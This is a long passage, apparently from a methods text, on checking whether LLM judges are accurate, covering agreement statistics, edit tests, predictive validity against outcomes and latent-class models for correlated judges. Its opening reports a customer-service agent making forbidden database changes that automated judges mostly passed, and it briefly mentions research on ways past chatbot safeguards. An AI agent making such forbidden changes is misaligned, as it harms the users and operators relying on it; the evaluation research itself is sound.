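When the judge graded the same conversation twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but its verdicts matched the database check only 56.2% of the time. It passed 929 of the 1,007 conversations that the check failed, and failed only 17 that the check passed.

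The judge therefore passed about 96% of all conversations. Passing all of them would have agreed with the database check 53.4% of the time, so reading the transcripts improved the judge's score by less than three percentage points. Its consistency is also less impressive than it looks, because a judge that passed conversations at random at the same rate would repeat its verdict about 90% of the time.

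Two people, one of them Im, labelled 120 of the conversations without seeing the automated verdicts or the answer key. After they settled their disagreements, their labels for whether the agent handled the task correctly matched the database check an estimated 82% of the time. If the database check is right, the human labels were far more accurate than this judge's verdicts.

The database check may itself sometimes be wrong. It failed some conversations that the annotators accepted and passed others they rejected. But the annotators agreed with each other on only 84% of cases before discussion, so some of those mismatches are probably human errors.

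The annotators confirmed 11 cases in which the agent had made a forbidden change to the database. The original judge passed all 11. Im then gave several judges the full transcripts, with and without the policy document:

| Judge | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Correct conversations failed (of 55) | Agreement with human labels on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10 | 1 | 60% |
| GPT-4.1-mini with policy | 11 | 0 | 62% |
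| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 | 62% |
| GPT-4.1 with policy | 10 | 3 | 62% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 0 | 40 | 58% |

The policy made almost no difference to the weaker judges. It made GPT-5.6 Sol so strict that it caught every forbidden change but also gave a failing grade to most of the conversations where the agent had done everything right. Eleven cases are too few to estimate rates precisely, and stronger models than these now exist.

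Im also tested a simple rule that checks only whether the agent changed the database when the task called for no change, or failed to change it when the task required one. The rule caught all 11 forbidden changes, but it was almost certain to, because Im counted a case only if the agent had made an unexpected change. The rule's 77% agreement with the human labels on the task is better evidence of how well it works. No judge did significantly better, although the rule uses one fact per task from the answer key.

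### Edits that should change the verdict

In an editing experiment covering four domains, Chen and colleagues changed whether a scientific claim went further than its evidence. Seven steady judges often missed these changes.

Suppose the evidence supports the sentence "The method may improve forecasts in this river basin." An editor can widen the claim to all river basins, or make it more certain by deleting "may". Either edit should lower the sentence's grade, but changing the format or clause order should not.

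One language model wrote the edits and a model from a different family checked them. Three people then judged whether one version of each sentence claimed more than the other, without knowing which was the original. The experiment used the 246 meaningful edits and 96 neutral ones whose intended effect most of them confirmed.

Some edits that the researchers meant to be neutral were not. To make sentences longer, the model added phrases such as "as is well known", which make a new claim. The annotators also disagreed about whether extra detail changes a claim. The researchers dropped both kinds of lengthening, so the experiment doesn't show how these judges react to length.

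The judges graded the sentences on a scale, and the researchers chose a cut-off for each judge to turn its grades into verdicts. They required each judge to keep its verdict on at least 90% of the neutral edits. The judges kept their verdicts on an average of 94.5% of these edits, which is high partly because of that requirement. At the same cut-offs, they changed their verdicts on only 31.9% of the meaningful edits.

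| Edit | Share of verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Strengthen a quantifier, such as "some" to "all" | 0.445 |
| Extend the claim to another field | 0.445 |
| Remove the conditions under which the result held | 0.379 |
| Present one observation as a general fact | 0.358 |
| Widen the population | 0.299 |
| Add an intensifier, such as "substantially" | 0.235 |
| Remove a hedge, such as "may" | 0.210 |
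| Neutral edits | 0.029–0.084 |

The judges responded to the meaning of the claims, since every meaningful edit changed far more verdicts than the neutral edits did. They were better at noticing when an edit made a claim cover more cases than when it made the claim more certain.

Consistency was a poor guide to how well a judge detected meaningful edits. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite always gave the same grade when it regraded a sentence, but it changed its verdict on only 41% of the meaningful edits. Claude Haiku 4.5 repeated its exact grade only 41% of the time, but it changed its verdict on 56% of the meaningful edits, more than any other judge.

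The score of 0.319 may understate how much the judges notice. A judge might notice an overstatement and lower its grade, but not by enough to cross the cut-off. The annotators also had an easier task, because they saw the two versions side by side while the judges graded individual sentences. The experiment doesn't show how often human graders would change their verdicts if they graded sentences individually too. Most of the judges were also small, cheap models.

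### How well style predicts human votes

Chen and colleagues also examined the labels that researchers use to validate judges. They trained simple predictors to identify which of two answers was labeled better, using only surface features such as length, punctuation and formatting. On 2,575 pairs from MT-Bench, the predictions matched the human votes 67.4% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

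A judge could therefore agree with two-thirds of those votes without understanding either answer. The result also casts doubt on the votes, since people may have rewarded longer or better-formatted answers regardless of content. But stronger models may also write longer answers, in which case length would predict the votes even if people had judged only the content. Chen and colleagues can't tell how much of the result comes from a preference for length.

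Such clues are hard to remove from a dataset. RewardBench limited the length of the preferred answers so that judges couldn't succeed just by choosing the longer one, and as a result, choosing the shorter answer is now right 59.7% of the time. RM-Bench presents its answers in three styles, and surface features predicted only 54.7% of its labels. On JudgeBench, Nandakishore found that choosing the longer answer is right 46.7% of the time, so a preference for length doesn't help there.

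### People and judges given the same errors

Researchers can separate style from quality by deliberately changing answers, and some have shown the same changes to both people and LLM judges. In *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (2024), Chen, Chen and colleagues took pairs of answers and added a factual error, a gender stereotype, fake references or decorative formatting to one answer in each pair. They then compared the choices people and models made with and without the change.

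A factual error should make an answer less likely to win, and a made-up reference shouldn't improve its chances. Both people and models were misled to varying degrees, and even the best judges at the time had considerable biases. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) used the same method to test judges with three kinds of false authority: book citations, website references and quotations from famous people.

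In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji asked crowdworkers, experts and language models to rate deliberately flawed answers. Answers with factual errors received better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. The teachers in our running example, who overrate tidy grammar, would be making a similar mistake.

*Label Effects* (Sun, Wu and colleagues) changed only the stated source of a text. Both people and LLM judges trusted the same information more when it was labeled as human-written.

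Shared biases like these raise the agreement between judges and people without making either more accurate. Other biases occur mainly in the judges. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) cites research in which language models marked down answers that expressed uncertainty, while people did not. This might help explain why the judges in the editing experiment so often missed the removal of a hedge, since a judge that marks down uncertainty could rate the more confident sentence as an improvement.

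*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared the accuracy of people and LLM judges. Nineteen undergraduates, who had all passed a placement test, and three small language models decided whether answers to 40 competition-style maths problems were correct. They saw either the answer alone or the answer with its working.

| Who judged the answers | Answer alone | Answer with working |
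|---|---|---|
| Students | 83.6% | 80.9% |
| Models answering immediately | 55.0% | 84.8% |
| Models allowed brief reasoning first | 85.0% | 90.8% |

When the models saw the working and had a little time to reason, they were about ten points more accurate than a student. The low figure of 55% is misleading because the researchers chose half of the problems from those a model had got wrong when it answered immediately. This selection probably lowered the models' accuracy in the other conditions too, so their lead might be larger on ordinary problems, although 40 problems is a small sample.

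The models beat a single student, but a reference label often combines several people's judgments. If three students were each right 80.9% of the time and made independent mistakes, their majority vote would be right about 90% of the time, the same as the models' best result. The experiment therefore supports the claim that these judges were better than one student, but not better than a majority vote of three.

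### From checkable answers to essays

Judging skill does not always carry over from one kind of checkable question to another, so a judge that is good at maths answers may not be equally good at essays. *SLMJury* (2026) compared the accuracy of small judges on maths and on general reasoning, and found a gap that ranged from under 10% to nearly 40%, depending on the model family. Qwen 2.5 was over 90% accurate on maths but below 65% on general reasoning, while Phi-4 did about equally well on both.

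In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), the best cheap judges did about as well as the leading models at deciding whether a proof should pass. But the leading models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.70 to 0.72 with the human scores, compared with 0.62 to 0.68 for the cheap judges. This modest difference suggests that a pass/fail test can miss differences in how well judges recognise degrees of quality.

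In the customer-service study, even the human labels were unreliable when the question required interpretation. When the two annotators judged whether the agent had followed the policy, their kappa was only 0.31, although they had met to agree on the criteria beforehand. None of the main automated evaluators matched the final labels more often than a rule that labeled every conversation compliant.

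We can still test some of the skills an essay judge needs. In the example of the closed main street, a researcher could delete essay B's reply to the shopkeepers' objection. Almost anyone would agree that this weakens the argument, so a judge of argument strength should give the essay a lower score. The researcher could also add spelling mistakes, which should not change the score.

*Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) added increasing numbers of factual errors to answers and checked whether the scores fell accordingly. For a small Gemma 3 judge, the correlation between the number of errors and the score was −0.63, where −1 would be perfect. A similar test for essays could remove one good reason at a time.

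A judge that fails such tests is plainly unfit to mark arguments, but passing them is much weaker evidence that it ranks different essays correctly. Suppose a judge gives one point for each good reason and ten points for tidy grammar. It would lower its score every time someone deleted a reason, but it could still prefer a tidy essay to a better-argued one with untidy grammar. Adding spelling mistakes would expose this judge if it were meant to measure only the strength of an argument, since spelling is irrelevant to that. But if it is meant to measure overall writing quality, grammar and argument both count, and no edit to a single essay can establish how much weight each deserves.

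## Predicting later outcomes

Later events can provide evidence about quality that edits to a text cannot. Suppose teachers and an LLM judge both score a set of essays in September, and the students take part in a debating contest in June. If the judge's scores predict the debating results better than the teachers' scores do, we have some reason to think the judge measured the students' arguments better. *Predictive validity* is the extent to which scores forecast an outcome that the scorers could not see. Comparing forecasts can favour either the judge or the teachers, which an agreement statistic cannot do.

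### Comparing two forecasts fairly

When the outcome is a number, the statistic to examine is the difference between two correlations:

$$\Delta=\mathrm{Cor}(M,Y)-\mathrm{Cor}(H,Y)$$

Here M is the judge's scores, H is the human scores for the same items, and Y is the outcome. A researcher should test the difference, Δ, for instance by randomly resampling the items many times and recalculating Δ each time. The test needs a fairly large number of items. With 100 essays, if each set of scores correlates with the outcome at about 0.45 and the two sets correlate with each other at 0.7, Δ has to reach about 0.14 to be statistically significant.

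When the outcome shows only which of two items did better, the researcher compares how often the judge and the humans picked the winner. Only the pairs on which they disagree affect the result, as in an adjudication, but here the outcome shows who was right.

Random noise in the outcome lowers both correlations by the same factor. It makes a difference harder to detect but favours neither side. Noise in the scores does favour one side, because it lowers only the correlation of the noisier scores. If one human rating has reliability ρ, the average of k ratings correlates with the outcome at

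$$\mathrm{Cor}(\bar H_k,Y)=\mathrm{Cor}(T,Y)\sqrt{\frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}}$$

where T is the true score. Suppose that the true score correlates with the outcome at 0.60 and a single teacher's marks have a reliability of 0.49, as in the earlier examples. One teacher's marks then correlate with the outcome at 0.42, the average of four at 0.53 and the average of twenty at 0.58. A judge that was no better than a teacher, but scored every essay several times, could easily appear to be the better forecaster.

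*Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores* (2026) reports that averaging several runs consistently improves models' scores of research quality, so each run of a judge has to count as a rating. Comparing equal numbers of model runs and human ratings is still only roughly fair, because averaging four teachers' ratings partly cancels out their individual biases, but averaging four runs of one model leaves the biases those runs share.

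### How the number of judgements decided a contest between marking methods

In a study that involved no LLM, Benton and Gallacher showed how much the number of ratings matters. They used 150 essays from a 2014 English Language GCSE, an exam that pupils in England usually take at 16. Examiners had scored the essays by comparative judgement, and 17 other examiners had each given every essay a mark. The outcomes were the pupils' marks for English coursework and their results in English Literature.

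| How examiners scored the essays | Judgements per essay | Correlation with coursework | Correlation with English Literature |
|---|---|---|---|
| One mark | 1 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| One mark, adjusted for each marker's severity and spread | 1 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Average of two marks | 2 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Comparative judgement | 13.4 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Comparisons reconstructed from marks | 13.4 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
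| Average of 17 marks | 17 | 0.66 | 0.74 |

Comparative judgement predicted both outcomes better than a single mark did, but it also used 13 times as many judgements. To test whether comparing essays directly explained the advantage, Benton and Gallacher took each pair of essays from the comparative study, looked up one marker's marks for both, and treated the essay with the higher mark as the winner. These reconstructed comparisons predicted the outcomes about as well as the real ones. The advantage therefore came from the number of judgements and the way the statistical model combined them, not from placing two essays side by side.

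The principal examiner's marks alone reached 0.61 and 0.69, better than the average of two ordinary markers, so the number of judgements wasn't all that mattered. The role of the statistical model is also open to dispute. *Comparative judgement without the fancy statistics* reanalysed published studies and found that leaving the model out reduced reliability and validity in only about a fifth of cases.

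In a newer study, *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking*, Walland and Benton (2026) tested how well comparative judgement and ordinary marking of GCSE English essays predicted pupils' marks for a similar essay in another exam. They recalculated the comparative judgement scores with different numbers of comparisons. With four comparisons per essay, the correlation was 0.61, slightly below the 0.64 for a single ordinary mark. It rose to 0.71 with ten comparisons and 0.74 with nearly 19. A researcher could have made either method look better by choosing the number of comparisons. No More Marking's LLM judges compare each piece of writing 18 times, so a fair test of their forecasts would need teachers to make 18 comparisons per piece too.

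Walland and Benton's results also give a reason not to choose a method by its reliability. When examiners ranked essays in packs of ten, the scores had a reliability of 0.92 but a correlation of only 0.64 with the outcome. A simplified mark scheme with five markers had a slightly lower reliability (0.90) but a higher correlation (0.73). The two methods scored different essays, but single marks predicted the outcome almost equally well in both sets.

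### Forecasting the results of experiments

The best-known case of language models forecasting better than experts comes from neuroscience. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) introduced BrainBench, a test built from recent journal abstracts. The test paired each abstract with an altered version that reported a different result, and test-takers had to pick the real one. The researchers counted a model as choosing the version whose text it predicted better.

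On average, the models were right 81.4% of the time and 171 neuroscientists 63.4% of the time. The people who rated their own expertise on an item highest were right 66.2% of the time. This compares one model with one person, so it meets the requirement of equal numbers. A majority vote among nine neuroscientists, each with the average accuracy of 63.4%, would be right about 80% of the time if their mistakes were independent, which they probably are not.

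Memorisation doesn't seem to explain the result. Luo and colleagues found no sign of it when they checked how predictable the abstracts were to the models, and the models did no better on articles from early 2023 than on later ones. It is less clear what skill the test measures. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on scientific text in reverse order also did very well on BrainBench, so a high score doesn't require anything like human reading. But the models did much worse when they saw only the sentences with the results, which suggests they also used the background and methods. BrainBench tests whether someone can tell what a study found. A badly designed study can have a predictable result, so the models' lead is not evidence that they are better judges of research quality.

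In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) chose a task closer to judging quality. They described two ideas for solving a problem in AI research, such as two ways of getting past a chatbot's safeguards, and asked which would do better on a set of benchmarks. The correct answer came from the published results. They criticise BrainBench as too easy because test-takers only have to tell an abstract from an altered copy of it.

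Their system was a version of GPT-4.1 further trained on 6,000 earlier pairs of ideas and connected to a search tool for older papers. Every test pair included at least one idea published after the model's training data ended. The system was right on 77% of 1,585 pairs, compared with about 52% for GPT-4.1 without the extra training. The 52% may understate that model's predictive ability, because an answer counted as right only if the model chose the same idea when the researchers reversed the order.

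To compare the system with people, Wen and colleagues had 25 language processing researchers judge 45 pairs, with five researchers on each pair. The majority vote was right on 48.9% of the pairs, and the system was right on 64.4%. The most accurate researchers on each topic together scored 60.0%, but that figure is biased upward because the same pairs were used to choose them and to score them.

The experts gave five ratings per pair, so the system did not win by having more ratings. But it won by only 29 correct answers to 22. If the system's successes were unrelated to the experts', we would expect the system alone to be right on about 15 pairs and the experts alone on about 8. Two equally good forecasters would produce a split at least that uneven about 21% of the time.

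The experts may have had almost no ability to forecast these results. Each expert agreed with the majority 75.1% of the time, but that majority included the expert's own vote, so five people tossing coins would agree with it 69% of the time.

The system also had thousands of past results to learn from, while the experts relied on their general experience. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants good forecasts, but it limits what readers can conclude from the experiment about LLM judges. Those judges normally work from a prompt, and GPT-4.1 did poorly until it learned from outcomes. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) uses 11,488 pairs and smaller models that also learn from past results.

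Wen and colleagues also tested the system on 33 comparisons involving unpublished ideas, so neither idea's result could have been in the training data. The system was right on 63.6% of them, but random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time.

### Reviewers' scores and citations

Scientific papers provide a good test because conferences keep the reviewers' scores and anyone can later count the citations. In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, Huang and Zhou (2026) studied papers submitted to ICLR 2025, a large machine learning conference. They had GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, score the papers from their titles and abstracts by several methods. For 126 of the papers, they then compared these scores with the citations each paper received over 17 months.

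| Source of the scores | Correlation with citations | After controlling for the reviewers' average |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the human reviewers | 0.568 | – |
| LLM scoring papers in groups of five | 0.380 | 0.304 |
| LLM comparing papers in pairs | 0.308 | 0.140 |
| LLM scoring one paper at a time | 0.238 | 0.090 |

The reviewers predicted citations better than any of the LLM methods. Their lead over the best LLM method is barely statistically significant (p ≈ 0.04, using the usual test for comparing two correlations with the same outcome).

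But each paper had about four reviewers. Huang and Zhou give two estimates of how reliable the reviewers' average score is, one for all submissions and one for a sample with more widely spread scores. Depending on which estimate applies, a single reviewer's score would correlate with citations at between 0.40 and 0.50. The lower figure is only slightly above the best LLM method's 0.380, though that method was the best of five, so its result may be partly due to chance.

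Repeated scoring helps the LLM too. When Huang and Zhou averaged five runs of the method that scores one paper at a time, its correlation with the reviewers' scores rose from 0.396 to 0.482. That was higher than the 0.410 for pairwise comparison, which had looked about as good as a single run.

The last column of the table answers a different question, whether the LLM's scores contain information that the reviewers' scores do not. For the group method, the calculation is

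$$\frac{0.380-0.242\times0.568}{\sqrt{(1-0.242^2)(1-0.568^2)}}=0.304$$

where 0.242 is the correlation between the LLM's scores and the reviewers' scores. The other two methods mostly repeated what the reviewers already knew, but the group method added something. A conference could therefore forecast citations better by combining both sets of scores, even though the LLM is the weaker forecaster on its own. The extra information could be about quality that the reviewers missed, or about something like the popularity of the topic.

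The reviewers had an unfair advantage, because their scores helped decide which papers the conference accepted, and accepted papers get more readers. This can't be the whole explanation, since the reviewers' scores also correlated with citations among accepted papers alone (0.430) and among rejected ones (0.408). Huang and Zhou note that a study of ICLR 2020 found much weaker correlations, 0.17 among papers accepted as posters and 0.22 among rejected or withdrawn ones.

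Akella, Siravuri and Rohatgi (2025), in *Pre-review to Peer review*, found the opposite. The scores that gpt-oss-120b gave after reading full papers correlated at 0.21 with citations over five years, compared with 0.14 for human reviewers' scores. The model was also slightly better at recognising papers that ended up in the most cited 1% of their field. Given one such paper and one ordinary paper, it would score the top paper higher 60.0% of the time, compared with 57.3% for the reviewers.

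The model may not be the better forecaster, for two reasons. First, a paper with a five-year citation count is at least five years old, so the model's training data may have included later papers that praised or built on it. The second and more serious problem is the choice of papers. Akella and colleagues describe their dataset as containing successful papers that reviewers had rated highly, successful papers that reviewers had missed, and unsuccessful papers that reviewers had overrated. It omits unsuccessful papers that reviewers had rightly marked down, and leaving out these correct judgements makes the human scores look less accurate than they are.

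Even if an LLM judge forecasts citations better than human reviewers, it might do so by favouring solid work in busy areas and still undervalue papers that change a field. Akella and colleagues measured how disruptive each paper was, meaning how far later work builds on it instead of on earlier work. Both humans and models gave lower scores to disruptive papers, but the correlation between score and disruptiveness was stronger for gpt-oss-120b (−0.21) than for the reviewers (−0.09).

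*Large language models for post-publication peer review* (2026) cites a comparison in which the link between LLM scores and citations also varied substantially by field. *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores* reports that LLM scores are about equally useful whether the model sees the full text or only the title and abstract. If reading the methods and results adds little, the judge is probably responding to the topic and to the authors' description of their work.

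Replication is a better measure than citations of scientific soundness because it depends on what happens when someone repeats the study. But a good forecaster of replication may not be judging quality in the ordinary sense. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026) compared two forecasts for 70 studies, one from markets in which experts bet on the results and the other from a simple statistic. The statistic's forecasts matched the actual replication rate well, while the markets' forecasts were somewhat too high (p = 0.084). The experts could draw on everything they knew about the field and the authors, which the statistic did not include, so its closer match to the replication rate does not show that it measures research quality better than they do.

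### Checking scores for open answers against multiple-choice results

In education, researchers can compare scores for written answers with the same person's multiple-choice answers, which need no human marker. *Beyond Agreement* (Thomas, Borchers and Koedinger, 2025) describes such a check on people learning to tutor. The trainees read about a pupil who had made a mistake in maths, wrote what they would say, and also chose the best reply from a list.

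Human graders' scores correlated with the multiple-choice results at 0.421, GPT-4o's at 0.406, and those of LearnLM, a Google model for education, at 0.477. Thomas and colleagues call the models' scores comparable to the human ones. They are right not to claim more, because with only 88 trainees, LearnLM's lead of 0.056 over the human graders would be statistically significant only if its scores and theirs correlated above about 0.95.

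The multiple-choice results are noisy. *Learning-Aware Reliability Estimation for Tutor Skill Assessment Using Large Language Models* (Borchers, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) examined 985 trainee tutors on 12 lessons and found a reliability of 0.652 for the multiple-choice questions and 0.733 for written answers scored by GPT-4. If the smaller study's questions were equally reliable, even a perfect measure of the same skill would be expected to correlate with them at only about 0.81. This noise weakens the test but doesn't favour the model or the graders.

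A bigger concern is that recognising a good reply is easier than writing one. A model that looked for key phrases from the lesson might predict the multiple-choice results well, because trainees who remember those phrases will also recognise them in a list. A human grader who noticed that a reply used the right words but would discourage a child might predict the results less well.

### When the better forecaster is the better measure

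Sometimes the outcome is the quality being measured. If "the better idea" means the one that scores higher on the benchmarks, then whoever predicts the benchmark results more accurately also measures idea quality more accurately. Wen and colleagues' experiment comes close to this case, although its comparison with experts is small and the benchmarks may not capture everything that makes an idea good.

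An outcome usually depends only partly on quality, so a judge that measures quality less accurately than human reviewers can still predict the outcome better by tracking its other causes. Suppose citations correlate at 0.5 with a paper's quality and at 0.5 with the popularity of its topic, and that quality and popularity are unrelated. If reviewers' scores correlate at 0.8 with quality and at zero with popularity, they will correlate with citations at 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. If the judge's scores correlate at 0.6 with each, they will correlate with citations at 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.60.

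If the researcher compared only papers on equally popular topics, the reviewers would do better than the LLM judge, at 0.46 against 0.43. But to do this, the researcher must know that popularity skews the comparison and be able to measure it.

Citations also depend on human opinion, since authors decide whom to cite and may share the tastes of the reviewers or the judge. Exam results have the same weakness. If the students in our example take a written exam in June and the examiners overrate tidy grammar, a September score that also overrates it will predict the results better than one that doesn't. Walland and Benton checked a related worry, that their outcome favoured ordinary marking because examiners had marked it in the ordinary way. Comparative judgement predicted the outcome equally well when the outcome was also scored by comparative judgement, but examiners still supplied those scores.

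Human scores can also determine which outcomes we can observe. If a college admits students by their teachers' marks, only students with high marks will have college results. Their marks will differ little, so they will correlate weakly with those results, while the judge's scores may still vary widely. The judge could then look better than the teachers even if it was worse at predicting success among all applicants.

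A convincing test would use several outcomes that depend on the quality being measured but are each also influenced by something different. For argument strength, a researcher could compare how well the judge's scores and an equal number of teachers' ratings predict the students' debating results, their results on a multiple-choice reasoning test, and how many readers change their minds after reading the essays. Confidence also helps in a debate, a wide vocabulary may help in a reasoning test, and an appealing style may help to persuade readers. If the judge's scores predicted all three outcomes better, no single one of these other influences could explain the whole difference, and the most plausible explanation would be that the judge measures argument strength better.

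## Estimating accuracy without any trusted labels

Many datasets contain no outcome or other criterion, only the verdicts of several raters. Statisticians can still estimate how accurate each rater is, because accurate raters tend to agree with one another. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, did this for people who record information about patients. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the error rates of diagnostic tests*, did it for medical tests. Both methods are *latent-class models*, which treat the truth about each item as a hidden category. They assume that raters make errors independently, meaning that among items with the same true answer, one rater is no more likely to be wrong when another is wrong.

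### How agreement reveals accuracy

Suppose two people and an LLM judge each decide whether essays answer the main objection to their argument. Half of the essays do, and each rater is as accurate on the essays that do as on those that don't. If we code "yes" as +1 and "no" as −1, the product of two raters' labels is +1 when they agree and −1 when they disagree. Two raters who agree on 68% of essays therefore have a mean product of 0.68 − 0.32 = 0.36.

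Each label is the true answer multiplied by +1 if the rater is right and by −1 if the rater is wrong. When we multiply two labels, the true answer cancels out. A rater with accuracy p has an average of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 for the remaining sign, and because the errors are independent, we can multiply the two raters' averages:

$$\mathrm{E}[X_iX_j]=(2p_i-1)(2p_j-1)$$

Suppose the two people have a mean product of 0.36 with each other and 0.48 with the judge. Multiplying the judge's two figures and dividing by the third leaves only the judge's accuracy:

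$$(2p_J-1)^2=\frac{0.48\times0.48}{0.36}=0.64$$

The square root is 0.8, so the judge is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 0.48 × 0.36 / 0.48 = 0.36 for each person. The square root is 0.6, which means an accuracy of 80%. If the assumptions hold, we can conclude without checking any essays that this judge is more accurate than either person and about as accurate as a majority vote of three such people.

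The agreement rates would be the same if the people were right 20% of the time and the judge 10%, with every correct answer switched between "yes" and "no". To rule this out, the researcher has to assume that the raters are mostly better than chance, which determines which hidden category means "yes".

Raters may also be better at recognising one kind of essay than the other. Three raters then have two error rates each, which makes seven unknowns with the share of "yes" essays. Three yes/no votes have eight possible patterns, whose frequencies add up to 1, so the data supply exactly seven independent numbers. Dawid and Skene found the best-fitting values with the *EM algorithm*, which guesses the true answers and uses that guess to estimate each rater's error rates. It then guesses again, giving more weight to the more accurate raters, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

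Hui and Walter showed that two raters can be enough if they rate two groups of items with different shares of "yes". This gives six unknowns and six independent frequencies. In principle, a researcher could use essays from two schools to compare one judge with one set of human labels this way. But *Diagnosing diagnostic tests* (2005) explains that the method assumes each rater is equally accurate in both groups. That is doubtful if one school's essays are harder to judge.

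### When raters share errors

Now suppose that one person and two related judges are each right 80% of the time. The judges' errors are independent of the person's, but the judges agree with each other on 95% of the essays. Both judges are wrong on 17.5% of the essays, compared with 4% if their errors were independent.

The judges' mean product is 0.90, and each judge's mean product with the person is 0.36. The formula gives

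$$(2p_{\text{judge}}-1)^2=\frac{0.90\times0.36}{0.36}=0.90 \qquad (2p_{\text{person}}-1)^2=\frac{0.36\times0.36}{0.90}=0.144$$

This puts each judge's accuracy at 97% and the person's at 69%, although all three are equally accurate. Torrance (1994), in *Latent Class Analysis of Diagnostic Tests*, studied how dependent errors affect such estimates. With only three raters, the problem can't be detected from the data, because three accuracies can fit the three agreement rates exactly.

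A fourth rater makes it possible to test for independence. If we add a second person who is also right 80% of the time and makes independent errors, there are six agreement rates and only four accuracies, and no set of accuracies fits. But the test does not show who shares the errors. Two explanations fit these votes:

| | Judges share errors | People share errors |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each person | 80% | 69% |
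| Accuracy of each judge | 80% | 97% |
| Agreement between the two people | 68% | 68% |
| Agreement between the two judges | 95% | 95% |
| Agreement between a person and a judge | 68% | 68% |

The judges are no better than the people under one explanation and much better under the other, but each pattern of four votes has the same frequency under both. Collecting more votes from the same raters would therefore not show which explanation is right. A researcher would need to check some essays against a trusted answer or have some other reason to believe that the people's errors are independent.

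Raters' errors can also be dependent without a shared bias, because some items are harder than others. If three raters are always right on half of the essays and right 60% of the time on the other half, each has an overall accuracy of 80%. The mean product for each pair of raters is 0.52, and the formula estimates each rater's accuracy at 86%.

A bias that all the raters share is undetectable. In the first example, the estimates were 80% for each of the two people and 90% for the judge. Suppose that grammar misleads all three on one essay in five, so that on those essays they favour the wrong answer as reliably as they favour the right answer on the others. The agreement rates and estimates stay the same, but the people are now right only 68% of the time and the judge 74%. A new rater who ignored grammar and was always right would get an estimate of 80%, below the biased judge's 90%. The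 hidden category, like the true score in classical test theory, includes the mistakes that all the raters tend to make.

### Panels of correlated judges

Language models make many of the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine leading models from seven families on three datasets for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Together, the nine models provided about as much information as two independent votes. The panel's accuracy was 8 to 22 percentage points lower than it would have been with independent votes, and the best single model did at least as well as the whole panel.

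If every pair of judges has the same error correlation ρ, then n votes are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent votes. Nine votes are worth two when ρ is about 0.44. At that correlation even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 2.3 votes, so adding similar models to a panel helps very little.

Kohli's datasets have 100 human annotations for each item. If the answer most annotators chose counts as correct, a mistake that several judges share is a case where they all disagreed with most annotators. The judges could be right in some of those cases.

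Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, try to correct for shared errors. Their method adds a term for each pair of judges:

$$P(J\mid Y=y)\propto\exp\Big(\sum_j h_j^{(y)}J_j+\sum_{j<k}W_{jk}J_jJ_k\Big)$$

Here Y is the hidden true answer, and J<sub>j</sub> is 1 if judge j votes "yes" and 0 otherwise. h measures how readily a judge votes "yes" for a given true answer, and W measures how much two judges tend to vote "yes" together beyond what their individual tendencies predict. The method estimates Y, h and W from the votes alone and gives less weight to judges that mostly repeat one another. In a more flexible version, W can also depend on Y.

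The researchers tested ten judges on three tasks. They used reference labels only to measure the accuracy of the final verdicts. The accuracies shown here are for the better version of their method on each task.

| Task | Simple majority | Weighted vote assuming independence | Vote adjusted for dependence | Source of the correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a passage answer a question? | 80.4% | 82.0% | 91.2% | Annotators |
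| Is a comment toxic? | 69.5% | 69.4% | 79.2% | At least half of the annotators |
| Is a summary accurate? | 56.1% | 73.7% | 80.6% | Falsehoods added on purpose |

Amazon Science's *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?* reports these as relative gains of 9% to 14%. The gains over the better of the two ordinary votes are 7 to 10 percentage points. These are larger than one might expect from Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, which reports that established ways of combining votes closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting. The two studies used different tasks and judges, and neither result rules out the other.

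The summary result is the best evidence that the method gets closer to the truth, because the researchers knew which summaries contained added falsehoods. The toxicity result shows only that the adjusted vote better predicts the majority human label. If the annotators and the judges both mistook dialect for hostility, for example, reproducing that mistake would raise the score.

Choosing judges from different companies does not guarantee independence. On toxicity, models from different companies still had an average link of 0.30, compared with averages of 0.44 to 0.57 for models from the same company. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were the most strongly linked pair on all three tasks. But on summaries, the two DeepSeek models had a link of only 0.098, slightly below the 0.111 average for models from different companies.

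Balasubramanian and colleagues also prove that assuming independence can cause errors however large the panel is. In their example, every judge is right more often than not, but on some items whose true answer is "yes", most judges vote "no". A method that assumes independence always gets those items wrong. The best method gets them right because very lopsided votes, even those for "no", occur only when the true answer is "yes". It would be hard to justify reading a real panel's votes this way without some known correct answers to confirm the pattern.

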